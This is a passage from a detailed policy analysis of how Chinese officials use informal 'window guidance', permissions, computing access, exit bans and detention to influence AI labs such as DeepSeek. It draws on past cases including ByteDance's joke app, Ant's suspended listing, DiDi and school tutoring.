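Chinese lawyers classify window guidance as administrative guidance, which means advice or encouragement that a company is legally free to ignore. Some local rules make this explicit. Under Hunan province's 2008 rules on administrative procedure, the recipient decides whether to follow guidance, and officials may not force anyone to accept it or punish anyone for refusing.

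Companies cannot sue over administrative guidance because it is voluntary in law. Article 1 of the Supreme People's Court's 2018 interpretation of the Administrative Litigation Law lists it among the official actions that courts will not review. The court's 2000 interpretation had excluded guidance from review only if it was "without compulsory force". The 2018 text dropped those words, which the court's judges considered redundant because, in their view, real guidance is never compulsory.

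That reasoning leaves a company with a narrow argument, that the supposed guidance was really a binding order. Another article of the 2018 interpretation helps a little. If an agency acted without issuing a document, a court should still accept the case as long as the company can prove that the act took place. The agency then has to show that it acted lawfully.

Proving that the act took place is the difficult part. Suppose an official phones a lab's founder and says this would be a bad time to train a very large model. The founder pauses the run and sues. The lab would need a recording, a message or a witness to prove what the official said. The agency could then reply that the official merely expressed a concern and the lab chose to pause. If the judges agree, they will dismiss the case without considering whether the request was reasonable. The CAC would be especially hard to sue because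 it is both a Party and a state body.

Companies have better options outside court. They can ask for the instruction in writing, which forces officials to decide whether to take responsibility for it. They can also appeal to another ministry, or to local leaders who want them to succeed. Or they can carry on and wait for a formal decision that they could contest, though officials might then punish them for something unrelated. A court would then examine the offence named in the penalty, and the unwritten instruction would probably never come up.

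### DeepSeek and Huawei's chips

In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing three people, reported that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's after the company's success that January. DeepSeek tried to train its next model on the Huawei chips but had persistent technical problems, and could not complete a successful training run even with Huawei engineers at its offices. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference (running a finished model). The problems were reportedly one reason DeepSeek missed a planned launch in May.

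If this account is right, officials persuaded DeepSeek to change how it trained an important model, and the company lost months as a result. The attempt failed because the chips were not good enough, and DeepSeek seems to have been free to change back. DeepSeek also had its own reasons to try what the officials asked, since American export controls made Nvidia chips hard to get. It would have gained nothing by agreeing to stop training altogether.

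By early 2026, another lab, Zhipu, had trained an image model entirely on Huawei chips, according to Nye and Sun (2026), in *PRC Tech Firms Practice Proactive Alignment*. They also report that DeepSeek gave the Chinese chipmakers Huawei and Cambricon early access to its V4 model, ahead of American suppliers. They think such companies now adapt to the state's priorities before anyone instructs them to, and describe DeepSeek as "policy-native" from the start.

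Nye and Sun's evidence allows other explanations. The United States had put Zhipu on a trade blacklist in January 2025, which gave it a strong commercial reason to learn to use Chinese chips. They also count as alignment the roughly 10,000 advanced chips that DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, bought before the American controls, but a company that expected a shortage would have bought them anyway. When a company does what officials want, outsiders often cannot tell whether it obeyed an instruction, guessed what officials would like or followed its own interests.

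Officials have been stricter with projects that the state pays for. In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that regulators had told data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. This is the closest reported example of guidance that stopped work already under way. But the state could cut off funding for these projects, a threat that would mean little to DeepSeek.

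### Foreign money and unreleased models

The mid-2026 talks about limiting foreign access to top Chinese models also covered unreleased models. The Ministry of Commerce led the meetings and the NDRC took part. The Reuters report, carried by The Straits Times, cites three unnamed people, one of whom said officials also raised the possibility of new limits on who could fund AI start-ups.

That last point is weak evidence that officials gave guidance on foreign capital. A single source described an idea under discussion, and the report did not say that officials had told any lab to reject an investor. Companies may still have acted on it, because a founder who hears at a ministry meeting that rules on investors may be coming has reason to avoid foreign money before any rule exists. Beijing had also ordered Meta that April to unwind its purchase of the start-up Manus, so founders already knew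 that the government could undo a foreign deal.

In October the commerce and science ministries published draft export controls covering AI models, with a month for public comment. Exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters would need a licence, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). The draft exempts technology that companies have already made public through open-source release or academic papers, according to the commerce ministry's notice.

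The draft was milder than the summer's discussions had suggested. Two of Reuters' sources had said that officials discussed limits on open models as well as closed ones, yet the ministry promised almost automatic licences for future open releases. Its spokesperson told CCTV News that officials had listened to major companies before publishing the draft. Companies that publish open models stood to benefit from milder rules and plausibly helped to bring them about, but officials may also have preferred light rules from the start.

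None of these reports describes an order to withhold or delay a particular model. However, DeepSeek now has an internal procedure that could make it easier for officials to block or delay a release if they wanted to. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the company published a risk policy on 3 December 2026. Under the policy, an ethics committee must approve the release of a model's weights if the model matches or exceeds the best open models in one of four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The committee has at least seven members from management, safety, legal and other teams, and can invite outside experts.

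DeepSeek presents the policy as a way to keep releasing open models safely, and nothing suggests that officials requested it as a means of control. But an official who wanted a model held back could now raise a safety concern with a committee member. If the committee then refused approval, DeepSeek would appear to outsiders to be following its own policy. The committee's approval is required only for releasing weights, so a refusal would not stop DeepSeek from training the model or using it internally.

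### Where guidance fails

Guidance works badly when different parts of the government want different things. In March 2026, as Nye and Sun note, the premier's annual report promised support for open-source AI communities. A few months later, officials at commerce ministry meetings were discussing limits on open models. A company that disliked the idea of limits could cite the premier's report, which was public and came from a more senior source.

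Companies can also comply with the wording of an instruction while getting what they need elsewhere. Officials discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips in China, but Chinese labs could still rent them in data centres abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from about six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing overseas. The threat to that access came from Washington. Beijing seems content with some of this foreign computing, since the October draft promises almost automatic licences for technology exports to data centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad. To stop a training run, officials would therefore need an instruction that also covered rented machines in other countries, which the chip guidance apparently did not.

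Companies sometimes refuse. Alibaba and Tencent declined to give customer loan data to a national credit-scoring scheme, according to a Financial Times report cited in ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*. Jeffrey Ding, who writes the newsletter, uses the case to argue that observers underestimate how often Chinese companies resist. The case dates from 2019, before regulators fined Alibaba and halted Ant's share listing, and companies might be more careful now.

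A more recent dispute concerns AI companions, chatbots that imitate a human personality and offer users emotional company. On 27 December 2025 the CAC published draft rules for them. The article likely to cause companies the most trouble required them to get separate consent from each user before training on their conversations. The existing standard let companies use conversations by default, as long as users could find the setting to refuse within four clicks. Chen He, a data compliance manager at a securities firm whose commentary Ding translated, expected AI companies to object together, because good training data was already scarce and few users would agree if asked directly.

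Chen also expected the final rules to differ considerably from the draft, as earlier AI rules had. The April 2023 draft on generative AI would have required companies to ensure that their training data was true and accurate, but the final version required them only to take effective measures to improve the data. A later security standard dropped a planned blacklist of data sources.

When the government released the final rules in April 2026, some companies still warned that rigid rules would hold back innovation, according to ChinaTechNews' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026). The rules cover services that offer "sustained emotional interaction". Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that they exclude customer service, education, work assistance and scientific research. These exclusions protect much of the large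 platforms' business, but that does not prove lobbying produced them.

Once the rules were final, the companies complied quickly and did more than the rules required. ByteDance announced that Doubao would shut down its feature for creating custom AI characters on 15 July, the day the rules took effect, and pointed users to a separate companion app. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alibaba was also withdrawing user-created characters from Qwen. The rules required safeguards, such as a reminder after two hours of continuous use and help for users in distress, but did not ban companions. *China rolls out new AI governance, data protection measures* (Li, 2026) describes the withdrawals as suspensions pending further review, which suggests that some companies found it safer to remove the feature before working out how to comply.

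This dispute followed a published draft, so companies had an exact text to criticise and a chance to comment. With window guidance they have neither, and because the instruction is private, their objections have to be private too. But a vague instruction is easier for them to interpret in their own favour. The companion case also suggests that companies give up a side feature much more readily than the data they need for training. An instruction to abandon a lab's next main model would threaten something even more valuable.

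### How far to trust anonymous reports

Almost every claim about window guidance to AI companies comes from anonymous sources, who could lose their jobs or face worse for talking about a private meeting with officials. They may also have something to gain by talking. A company can leak a proposal to stir up opposition to it, and an official can leak one to see how companies react.

Some claims in the Reuters account of the 2026 meetings are better supported than others, so it helps to judge each one separately.

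| Claim in July 2026 | Unnamed sources | What followed in October |
|---|---|---|
| Officials met leading companies about foreign access to AI models | Three | The ministry said it had consulted major companies before drafting export controls |
| Limits might cover open as well as closed models | Two | The draft covers large models but promises open releases almost automatic licences |
| Leaking AI technology might become a national security offence | One | Not covered by the export notice |
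| New rules might limit who can fund AI start-ups | One | Not covered by the export notice |

The ministry's statement makes the first claim much more credible, though it does not mention the specific meetings Reuters described. The last two claims are as uncertain as they were in July, because an export notice would not cover them.

Newspapers around the world carried the same Reuters story on the meetings, so their articles count as one source. The evidence in the H20 case is stronger because several news organisations did their own reporting and Nvidia's sales figures were consistent with it. The account of DeepSeek's trouble with Huawei chips is less well supported, because it came from one newspaper and neither company confirmed it.

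Official silence proves little, because Chinese officials and companies often do not answer reporters' questions, whether a story is true or false. The commerce ministry, the NDRC and the three companies named in the July report did not answer Reuters' questions. An agency could also truthfully deny that it had "ordered" companies to stop buying a chip if its officials had only advised against it. A denial is more informative when it covers the whole event, for example by saying that no meeting took place.

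News reports are also a poor guide to how often guidance succeeds. Journalists are more likely to hear about an instruction that upsets a large company than about one that a small lab quietly follows or ignores. An instruction to pause a training run could stay secret for a long time if only a founder and a few engineers knew about it, and outsiders might notice only that a model was late.

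## Why companies obey unwritten instructions

Window guidance carries no penalty of its own. Companies usually follow it because they fear losing something else that officials control, such as a licence, a data centre, a loan or the founder's freedom to travel. Most of these pressures work slowly and discourage new projects more than they stop current ones. Officials could act faster by cutting off computing that a lab rents in China or by detaining its founder, but there are no reports of them doing either to stop a lab's research.

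Companies have many chances to learn what officials want. The CAC and other regulators held 1,998 regulatory talks in the first 500 days after the Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017, according to von Carnap (2025) in *Private Enterprise under Xiconomics*. They held 11,159 in 2024 alone. These figures do not separate AI companies from others, and they exclude the confidential "tea chats" in which officials remind executives of political limits.

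The table sets out what officials could use to back up a request. The times are rough estimates.

| Pressure | Who controls it | Time until it hurts | Formal decision needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing of a new AI service | CAC and local cyberspace offices | Weeks or months | Not for a delay |
| App-store listing | App stores, under pressure from regulators | Hours or days | Not if the store agrees to a request |
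| Share listing | Stock exchange and securities regulator | Months | Not for a delay |
| Rented computing in China | State carriers and private cloud companies | Hours | Not if the supplier agrees to a request |
| Electricity | State-owned grid companies | Minutes | The grid company would need a lawful reason |
| New chips | Several ministries | Months | Often not |
| State investment, loans and orders | Funds, banks and government customers | Months | No |
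| Exit ban | Ministries, courts and investigators | At the next trip abroad | Yes, but the person may not see it |
| Detention | Anti-corruption investigators or police | At once | Yes |

### Permissions

Officials can delay an approval without refusing it. A CAC reviewer can hold up a new chatbot for weeks by asking for more documents, and the company has no decision to contest. A lab that regularly launches new services has to deal with the same reviewers each time.

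An app that is already available is easier to restrict quickly. The companies that run China's app stores also depend on regulators, so they have little reason to refuse a request to remove it. Removal would stop new downloads, but existing users could keep the app and its website might still work.

DeepSeek is preparing to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, which gives officials another way to put pressure on it, because the listing would need the exchange's approval and registration with the securities regulator. A delay would matter less to DeepSeek than to a lab short of cash, such as StepFun.

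These permissions all concern products or shares, and a lab can train a model without them. Officials who used them to influence training would be threatening a different part of the business, which works less well on a lab with few products.

### Computing power in China

Training depends on chips and electricity, so control over them would be more useful for halting a lab. Nye and Sun argue that the Party and state have "commanding leverage over advanced computational infrastructure". They point to national projects that route computing work through state-directed facilities, and to city vouchers that pay for start-ups' computing. In March 2025 Shenzhen gave more than 40 companies nearly 200 million yuan in vouchers, up to 10 million each. Shanghai followed with 6 billion yuan in vouchers that could cover a qualifying company's entire bill for renting computing power.

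A small start-up may be unable to train a model without vouchers. They matter much less to DeepSeek, because Shenzhen's largest grant would be less than 0.01% of what the company has reportedly raised.

Nye and Sun's own examples contradict their further claim that the state monopolises computing resources. High-Flyer bought its advanced chips with trading profits, and Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan over three years on cloud and AI infrastructure. The state regulates this privately owned hardware and can influence what companies buy next, but it does not operate it.

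Officials have the most direct control over machines that a lab rents from China Mobile or China Telecom. Both carriers are state-owned, so officials could order them to suspend a customer's service through the ordinary chain of command. The lab might hear only that the carrier had a technical problem. Officials could also ask a private cloud company to suspend service. The company would lose a paying customer if it agreed, but it would also want to stay on good terms with the officials. It is unclear how much computing power DeepSeek rents.

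Cutting off the electricity is the quickest way to stop machines that a lab owns. State-owned grid companies supply most of China's power, and a safety inspection could provide a reason to disconnect a building. The cut would also affect any other company using the same data centre. The lab would lose only the work since its last saved copy of the model, and could continue when the power returned.

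Officials can also put pressure on companies through their chip supply, though this works more slowly. They have discouraged companies from buying Nvidia chips, and they can influence which companies get scarce Chinese chips first. Neither step stops a lab from using the chips it already has.

### Computing power abroad

Chinese labs also rent advanced chips in other countries, where Chinese officials cannot tell the supplier to disconnect a lab. How much computing is available there depends largely on US export controls, which cover most of the best chips.

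Until recently those controls restricted owning chips much more than renting them. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company with headquarters in China or to its subsidiaries elsewhere. The US Commerce Department confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement still applied, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. But a foreign operator could buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese lab.

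Washington then tried to close this gap. A January 2026 rule from BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, required companies seeking licences for certain chip sales to list remote users in China and several other countries. The House of Representatives passed a separate bill on remote access by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

The most important change came on 19 November 2026, with a US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). Washington can still grant licences, so Chinese companies may still be able to rent some of this computing power. How much Chinese labs lose will depend on how many licences Washington grants and how well it can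 identify the data centres' real customers.

The American rule could unintentionally help Beijing control Chinese labs. A lab that loses access to rented machines abroad will probably try to move the work to China, where officials can pressure the supplier.

Beijing still has some power over the computing that Chinese labs use abroad. A lab's managers and most of its engineers live in China, and officials can tell them to cancel a contract. China's new regulations on outbound investment, in force since July 2026, also allow officials to supervise overseas projects from start to finish, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The regulations would probably affect a lab building its own data centre more than one renting machines by the month.

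### State money and customers

State investors can decline to join a lab's next funding round, state banks can refuse a loan, and government offices can buy a competitor's product. None of them has to give a reason, and each can describe the choice as a normal business decision. A lab usually has months to look for other money, unless its cash is already running out.

Local government has supported Hangzhou's technology companies for decades. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek, Unitree, and the Six Dragons* describes a start-up programme from 2010, rent subsidies, and a "chain leader" system in which senior officials coordinate with the main companies in an industry. It credits this support with part of DeepSeek's success, but the specific beneficiaries it names are other companies, such as the robot maker Unitree, and it gives no figure for money paid to DeepSeek. It notes that DeepSeek probably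 does its most important work in Beijing, which would reduce the support Hangzhou could threaten to withdraw.

Government customers matter more to a cloud company than to a lab that gives its models away. Nye and Sun attribute much of the growth in Alibaba's cloud business to state-linked buyers. A government office can download DeepSeek's open model and run it on its own machines, so DeepSeek may earn nothing from that office.

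### Travel limits and exit bans

Officials can also pressure individuals. Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* cites a March 2025 Wall Street Journal report that officials had advised AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States and other Western countries. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris the month before, though his reason is unknown.

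That spring DeepSeek's executives restricted some AI researchers' travel abroad, according to three people cited in The Information's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded*. Two others said the Zhejiang provincial government had begun screening investors before they met the company's leaders. NDTV's summary of the same report adds that High-Flyer was holding key employees' passports. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* notes that it was unclear whether the company or the authorities had decided on the travel limits. DeepSeek had its own reason to limit travel, which was to keep its researchers away from foreign recruiters.

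Later reports describe a larger role for the state. In May 2026 unnamed sources told Bloomberg that people doing advanced AI work at DeepSeek and Alibaba needed official approval to go abroad, according to Information Age, an Australian technology publication. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes researchers handing their passports to their employers. By late September officials also required travel approval for the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by the Ukrainian site InternetUA.

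A formal exit ban is a decision by an authorised body, which border officers then enforce. An employer that keeps an employee's passport has not imposed one. The main legal basis for formal bans is Article 12 of the National People's Congress' *Exit-Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012). The article bars criminal suspects from leaving, and courts can bar people involved in unresolved civil cases. A central government department can also stop a citizen from leaving if it decides that national security or interests "may be compromised".

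State Council Order 841, in force since 15 September 2026, added a ground for exit bans that is aimed more closely at technology. According to the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), the commerce ministry and other departments can bar citizens from leaving China who break export-control or technology-transfer rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security. The order sets no maximum length for these bans. Officials must explain the facts, legal basis and means of appeal in writing, but they can withhold this notice if it might affect national security or a criminal investigation.

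Song and Guan, lawyers at Han Kun, stress that the order does not create a general system of exit approvals. They read the new provision as requiring a violation, so officials cannot use it against someone merely for working at a particular company. The travel approvals that Bloomberg describes therefore seem to go further than the provision allows. Officials could try to justify them under the broader national security clause in Article 12, but have not published a decision that does so.

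That older clause already existed when authorities reportedly stopped the chief executive of the AI company Manus from leaving China in March 2026, during the dispute over the company's sale to Meta. Order 841 came later and, according to the Japanese trade-security centre CISTEC, now gives an explicit basis for such bans. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist quoted in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), expects outsiders to learn only from actual cases how widely Beijing applies the new rules.

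The reported travel limits seem intended to keep valuable research in China. An exit ban would not stop a training run, because the person under it could keep working there. But a founder who cannot leave has fewer ways to resist a later request, and must now also consider family members.

### Detention and the case of Bao Fan

Detention is the harshest pressure on an individual. Corruption investigators use a form called *liuzhi*, or retention in custody, which the Supervision Law has authorized since 2018, although people often describe the detention of Chinese businesspeople as extra-legal. The state's supervisory commissions, which work jointly with the Party's discipline bodies, mainly investigate public officials, but they can also detain private citizens whom they suspect of paying bribes.

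The law sets several conditions for custody, and *Supervision Law (Amendment)* (Zhu and Wei, 2024) gives both the original and revised versions. Investigators must already have some evidence of a serious offence and still have important questions to resolve. They also need a specific reason for custody, such as a complex case or a risk of flight. The commission's leaders decide together, and a city commission needs approval from the level above. Investigators must give written notice and normally tell the family and employer within 24 hours, but they can delay telling them if doing so might obstruct the investigation.

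Under the 2018 law, detention could last three months and be extended once by up to three more. A revision in force since June 2025 allows up to 14 months in some cases, according to Caixin's *China Bolsters Graft Watchdog With New Powers* (2025). Neither version provides for a lawyer. Detainees can complain to the commission holding them and then to the one above it, but the law does not offer them a court hearing on their detention.

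Chinese authorities investigated about 26,000 people suspected of giving bribes in 2024 and sent 4,271 of them to prosecutors, according to China Daily (2025). The figures do not include how many spent time in custody.

Detention can take a founder away from a company for months, as happened to Bao Fan of the investment bank China Renaissance. Bao had arranged some of the largest mergers among Chinese internet companies. Party discipline officials detained him on 7 February 2023 in an investigation into suspected bribery, according to a Chinese newspaper report cited by CNN (2023). They extended his detention on 7 May, when the first three months allowed by law ran out.

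China Renaissance at first said only that it could not reach Bao Fan. On 26 February it told the Hong Kong stock exchange that he was cooperating with "certain authorities", according to Caixin's *Investment Banker Bao Fan Is Aiding an Investigation, China Renaissance Says* (2023). The investigation grew out of one into Cong Lin, a former state banker who had become the company's president. Investigators had already questioned Bao several times about a loan that Cong helped arrange, according to a Wall Street Journal report in The Standard's *Top banker detained over graft probe*.

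Bao stayed in custody beyond the six months that *liuzhi* then allowed. Investigators could have passed him to prosecutors, who have their own powers of detention, but officials did not explain his status. Wang's *Where is China Renaissance Headed?* (February 2025) cited several people who said the case had gone to prosecutors. One issue was whether Cong's large bonus for joining the company was a bribe. Bao left custody that August and was no longer under investigation, according to unnamed sources in Caixin's *China Renaissance Founder No Longer Under Investigation, Sources Say* (2025).

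China Renaissance suffered badly but did not close. Its auditors could not reach Bao, so the company delayed its annual results, and trading in its shares stopped in April 2023. The shares fell 72% on the day trading resumed in September 2024, according to a Reuters report in DealStreetAsia, *High-profile Chinese dealmaker Bao Fan released from detention after two years*. Yet Caixin's *China Renaissance Founder Bao Fan Remains in Custody* (2023) reported that, six months after Bao disappeared, the company said an executive committee was running the business normally.

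Bao's case shows how quickly a founder can disappear and how little the company may learn. It does not show that officials use detention to enforce window guidance, since nothing suggests that investigators detained him for ignoring it. Still, a lab founder with an old payment or an awkward hire to explain might comply even if the official never mentions detention. The founder's absence alone would not stop a training run, because the engineers could continue until another manager told them to stop.

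Using detention this way would also conflict with the revised Supervision Law, which forbids investigators from illegally interfering in a company's operations. The written decision to detain the founder would concern bribery or some other offence, and that legal basis would not make it lawful to use the detention to stop the lab's research.

### Acting before officials ask

A company that fears these pressures may try to please officials before being asked. Nye and Sun, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, trace this behaviour to the punishment of large platforms after 2020. Their strongest statement of the claim is that "alignment is the primary objective; profit follows".

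In February 2025 Xi told leading entrepreneurs to support the Party's economic goals, and a week later Alibaba announced its 380-billion-yuan investment plan. The timing suggests that Alibaba wanted officials to notice. But the company is unlikely to have designed a plan of that size in a week, and it had good commercial reasons for it. By September 2025, sales of its AI products had more than doubled year on year for nine quarters in a row, and managers said they could not install servers fast enough to meet demand.

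High-Flyer, the trading fund that founded DeepSeek, announced in April 2023 that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence, ten months before regulators cracked down on a rival fund. Nye and Sun see High-Flyer's move as partly an escape from a politically risky industry. The release of ChatGPT five months earlier could also explain it, since many companies without a trading business made the same choice.

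They also cite DeepSeek's decision to publish models under a very permissive licence, which no policy required. The premier promised to support open-source AI only after DeepSeek's open models had succeeded. The company may have guessed what Beijing would want, but Beijing may equally have adopted a policy that DeepSeek had shown to work.

Other cases are hard to reconcile with the claim that alignment comes first. Manus accepted a $2 billion offer from Meta when Beijing was plainly anxious about losing AI technology, and the government later forced the companies to undo the deal. In September 2026, according to InternetUA, the CAC was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' requests to the American model Claude. If they did, two of China's best-known labs sent data to a foreign competitor because it was useful to them. DeepSeek also went back to Nvidia's chips when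 Huawei's did not work well enough for training.

A weaker version of Nye and Sun's argument fits the evidence better. When several plans could make money, companies have good reason to choose one that officials like and to publicize it. They also avoid plans that seem likely to bring punishment. The evidence does not show that they regularly give up something valuable before anyone asks.

### Why anticipation is hard to measure

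When a company correctly anticipates what officials want, there is no instruction or refusal, and outsiders often don't know that a project was abandoned. Suppose a lab considers ten projects that officials would dislike. Managers drop eight and announce two. Officials object to both, and the lab gives up one. Outsiders see officials succeed half the time, although the lab dropped nine of the ten projects.

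If managers dropped the other eight projects because they feared officials, Beijing's influence stopped nine, but if they did so because the projects would have lost money, it stopped only one. The public record would be the same in both cases. Interviews might not show which is true either, since managers have reason to tell officials that they acted out of loyalty and to tell foreign customers that they acted for commercial reasons.

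Researchers can learn more from cases in which profit and official wishes clearly conflict. They can also look for sudden policy changes and check whether companies with more to lose respond first. Both methods need a fairly clear record of what officials wanted and when, and window guidance does not leave one.

Almost all the evidence that labs anticipate Beijing's wishes comes from years when Beijing wanted more AI. A lab that trained a larger model in those years was pursuing its own ambitions as well as pleasing officials, so its behaviour reveals little about whether it would abandon the model if officials changed their minds.

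## How Beijing has stopped companies before

Chinese officials have stopped parts of private companies' business many times, sometimes quickly. In 2018 ByteDance agreed within hours to an order to close a joke app, and in 2020 the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's share listing a day after regulators summoned the company's leaders. Larger changes, such as shutting down for-profit school tutoring or undoing Meta's purchase of Manus, took months. Officials are not known to have used a Party organisation or a special management share in any of these cases, none of which involved a company's internal research.

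Officials rarely disclose when they made a decision, so the times given here run from the first known notice to the company, unless stated otherwise.

### ByteDance's joke app

Neihan Duanzi was an app for sharing jokes and short videos, with more than 17 million monthly users by mid-2017, according to Sixth Tone's *The Last Laugh*. Its troubles began on 29 March 2018, when state television criticised advertisements on Toutiao, ByteDance's much larger news app. On 4 April the state broadcasting regulator publicly reprimanded Toutiao for immoral content and for showing programmes without a permit.

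Five days later Toutiao and three competing news apps disappeared from app stores. No agency explained why, according to The Diplomat's *China’s Top News Apps Fall Victim to Government Ban* (2018). Chinese news reports said Toutiao would be unavailable for three weeks and the others for between three days and two weeks.

On 10 April the regulator ordered ByteDance to close Neihan Duanzi permanently. In an apology reproduced by China Media Project, the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, wrote that he had received the notice that afternoon. The authorities had closed the app by 18:37, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on 'dirty jokes' by closing app, WeChat account* (2018). If both are right, the shutdown came less than seven hours after the notice. But Zhang posted his apology at about four the next morning and wrote that the company "will" close the app, so the shutdown may have come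 slightly later.

The regulator published its order the same day. The text quoted in Global Voices' *No Laughing Matter* (2018) cites vulgar content and users' objections, but no law. It is unclear whether ByteDance also received a formal penalty decision that it could have contested.

ByteDance's other main apps survived. Douyin temporarily turned off comments and live streaming, and Toutiao closed five of its channels, including those for jokes and funny pictures. Zhang also promised to increase the company's content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000, as Mo (2018) reported in *Regulator Finds Nothing to Laugh About With Joke-Sharing App*.

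### Ant's listing and Jack Ma's silence

Ant, the financial company behind the payment app Alipay, was due to list in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020, in a record share sale worth about $37 billion. On 24 October its founder, Jack Ma, told a conference in Shanghai that regulators were stifling innovation and that Chinese banks thought like pawnshops.

*How billionaire Jack Ma fell to earth* (Zhai, Zhu and Leng, 2020) gives the best account of the next ten days, based on interviews with unnamed officials, executives and investors. Regulators began compiling critical reports on Ant's business, and the State Council's general office sent senior leaders, including Xi, a report on the public reaction to the speech. Officials including Liu He, a vice premier close to Xi, then gave regulators written instructions.

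On 2 November regulators published draft rules that would make online lenders provide at least 30% of any loan they made jointly with a bank. Only 2% of the loans Ant arranged were on its own books. The same day, four regulators summoned Ma and Ant's two top executives. The listing was suspended the next day.

The Shanghai Stock Exchange formally made the decision to suspend Ant's listing. Its *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) cited two articles of its listing rules and the national registration rules. It said Ant might no longer qualify because of the summons and the changed regulatory environment, both of which regulators had brought about the day before.

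The Wall Street Journal later reported, citing unnamed officials, that Xi had personally decided to stop the listing (Reuters, 2020). In public, the securities regulator called the suspension a legal decision by the exchange, according to *Postponed Ant Group IPO a legal decision by Shanghai bourse* (Shi, 2020). In *Q&A on the Suspension of IPO by Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2021), the exchange described the refunds to investors, which began on 5 November, as a decision by Ant and its underwriters. If the anonymous accounts are right, a political decision was presented to the public as routine decisions by the exchange and the company.

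About five years earlier, Ma had appealed to officials above the central bank to oppose its plans for Ant, and the bank had dropped them, according to Zhai and colleagues. Ant denied that he had bypassed the usual process. His connections seem to have protected him from individual regulators, but not once the top leaders took an interest.

After the speech, Ma did not appear in public for 88 days. On 20 January 2021 he spoke to rural teachers in a 50-second video, according to DW's *Jack Ma reappears after government crackdown* (2021). Asia Times noted that he later spent time in Tokyo with his family. Officials announced no measure against him, and nobody has established whether they told him to stay quiet or he chose to. He gave up control of Ant in January 2023. He returned to official favour in February 2025, when he attended a meeting with Xi alongside DeepSeek's founder, according to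 Caixin Global's *Xi's Symposium Sparks Stock Surge* (2025).

Ant kept running Alipay throughout and continued to lend, though regulators made it restructure its lending business. In July 2023 they fined Ant 7.1 billion yuan and announced a return to normal supervision of the industry (Hong Kong Free Press, 2023).

### DiDi's early listing and late fine

DiDi is a rare documented case of a company ignoring window guidance. Weeks before DiDi listed in New York, the CAC suggested that it delay the listing and check its network security, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Euronews (2021). DiDi went ahead on 30 June 2021, under pressure from investors who wanted to be paid, and raised $4.4 billion.

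No rule required Didi to delay its New York listing. A regulatory source quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Didi Chuxing ‘forced its way’ to a New York listing* acknowledged that a data assessment was not yet a formal part of the process. The regulators' guidance may also have been ambiguous. A person close to them told Caixin Global (2021) that they had approved the listing "in principle" but wanted the data problems resolved first.

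Officials then turned to public orders. On 2 July the CAC's review office announced a cybersecurity review and stopped DiDi from registering new users. Two days later the CAC ordered app stores to remove the main app, citing illegal collection of personal information. On 9 July it ordered them to remove 25 more DiDi apps. Customers who already had the app could still book rides, according to Caixin Global's *Timeline* (2021).

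The announcement of the DiDi review, which appears in DigiChina's *Translation* (2021), relied on the Cybersecurity Review Measures. These mainly covered the network equipment and services that operators of critical infrastructure buy, and did not mention selling shares abroad. On 10 July the CAC proposed an amendment that would require a review before any internet company with more than a million users raised money overseas, as Caixin Global (2021) reported. Officials had acted against DiDi before they proposed a rule that clearly covered its situation, so an AI lab can't rely on the lack of a suitable law to protect it.

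Such reviews normally took 45 days, but the CAC did not impose its US$1.2 billion fine on DiDi until 21 July 2022, 382 days after the order to app stores. It also fined the company's chief executive and president 1 million yuan each. An unnamed CAC official accused DiDi of "feigning compliance", in a statement translated by Webster (2022).

By then DiDi had withdrawn its shares from New York. It could not register new users for 18 months, until January 2023. The CAC never stopped DiDi's main business, but damaged the company badly. DiDi's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 90% to 70%, according to Caixin Global's *Didi Gets Green Light to Sign Up New Users* (2023).

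### School tutoring

On 24 July 2021 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council published a policy to reduce schoolchildren's workload. It required companies that taught school subjects to children in compulsory education, roughly ages 6 to 15, to become non-profit. It also banned them from raising money on the stock market and from teaching at weekends or during school holidays. A Party commission chaired by Xi had approved the policy in May.

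The policy's text leaked on 23 July, and shares in the largest tutoring companies listed in New York fell by more than half that day. The lessons took longer to stop because officials gave companies until the end of the year to convert. New Oriental and TAL, two of the largest, announced they would end these classes by 31 December, 160 days after the policy came out.

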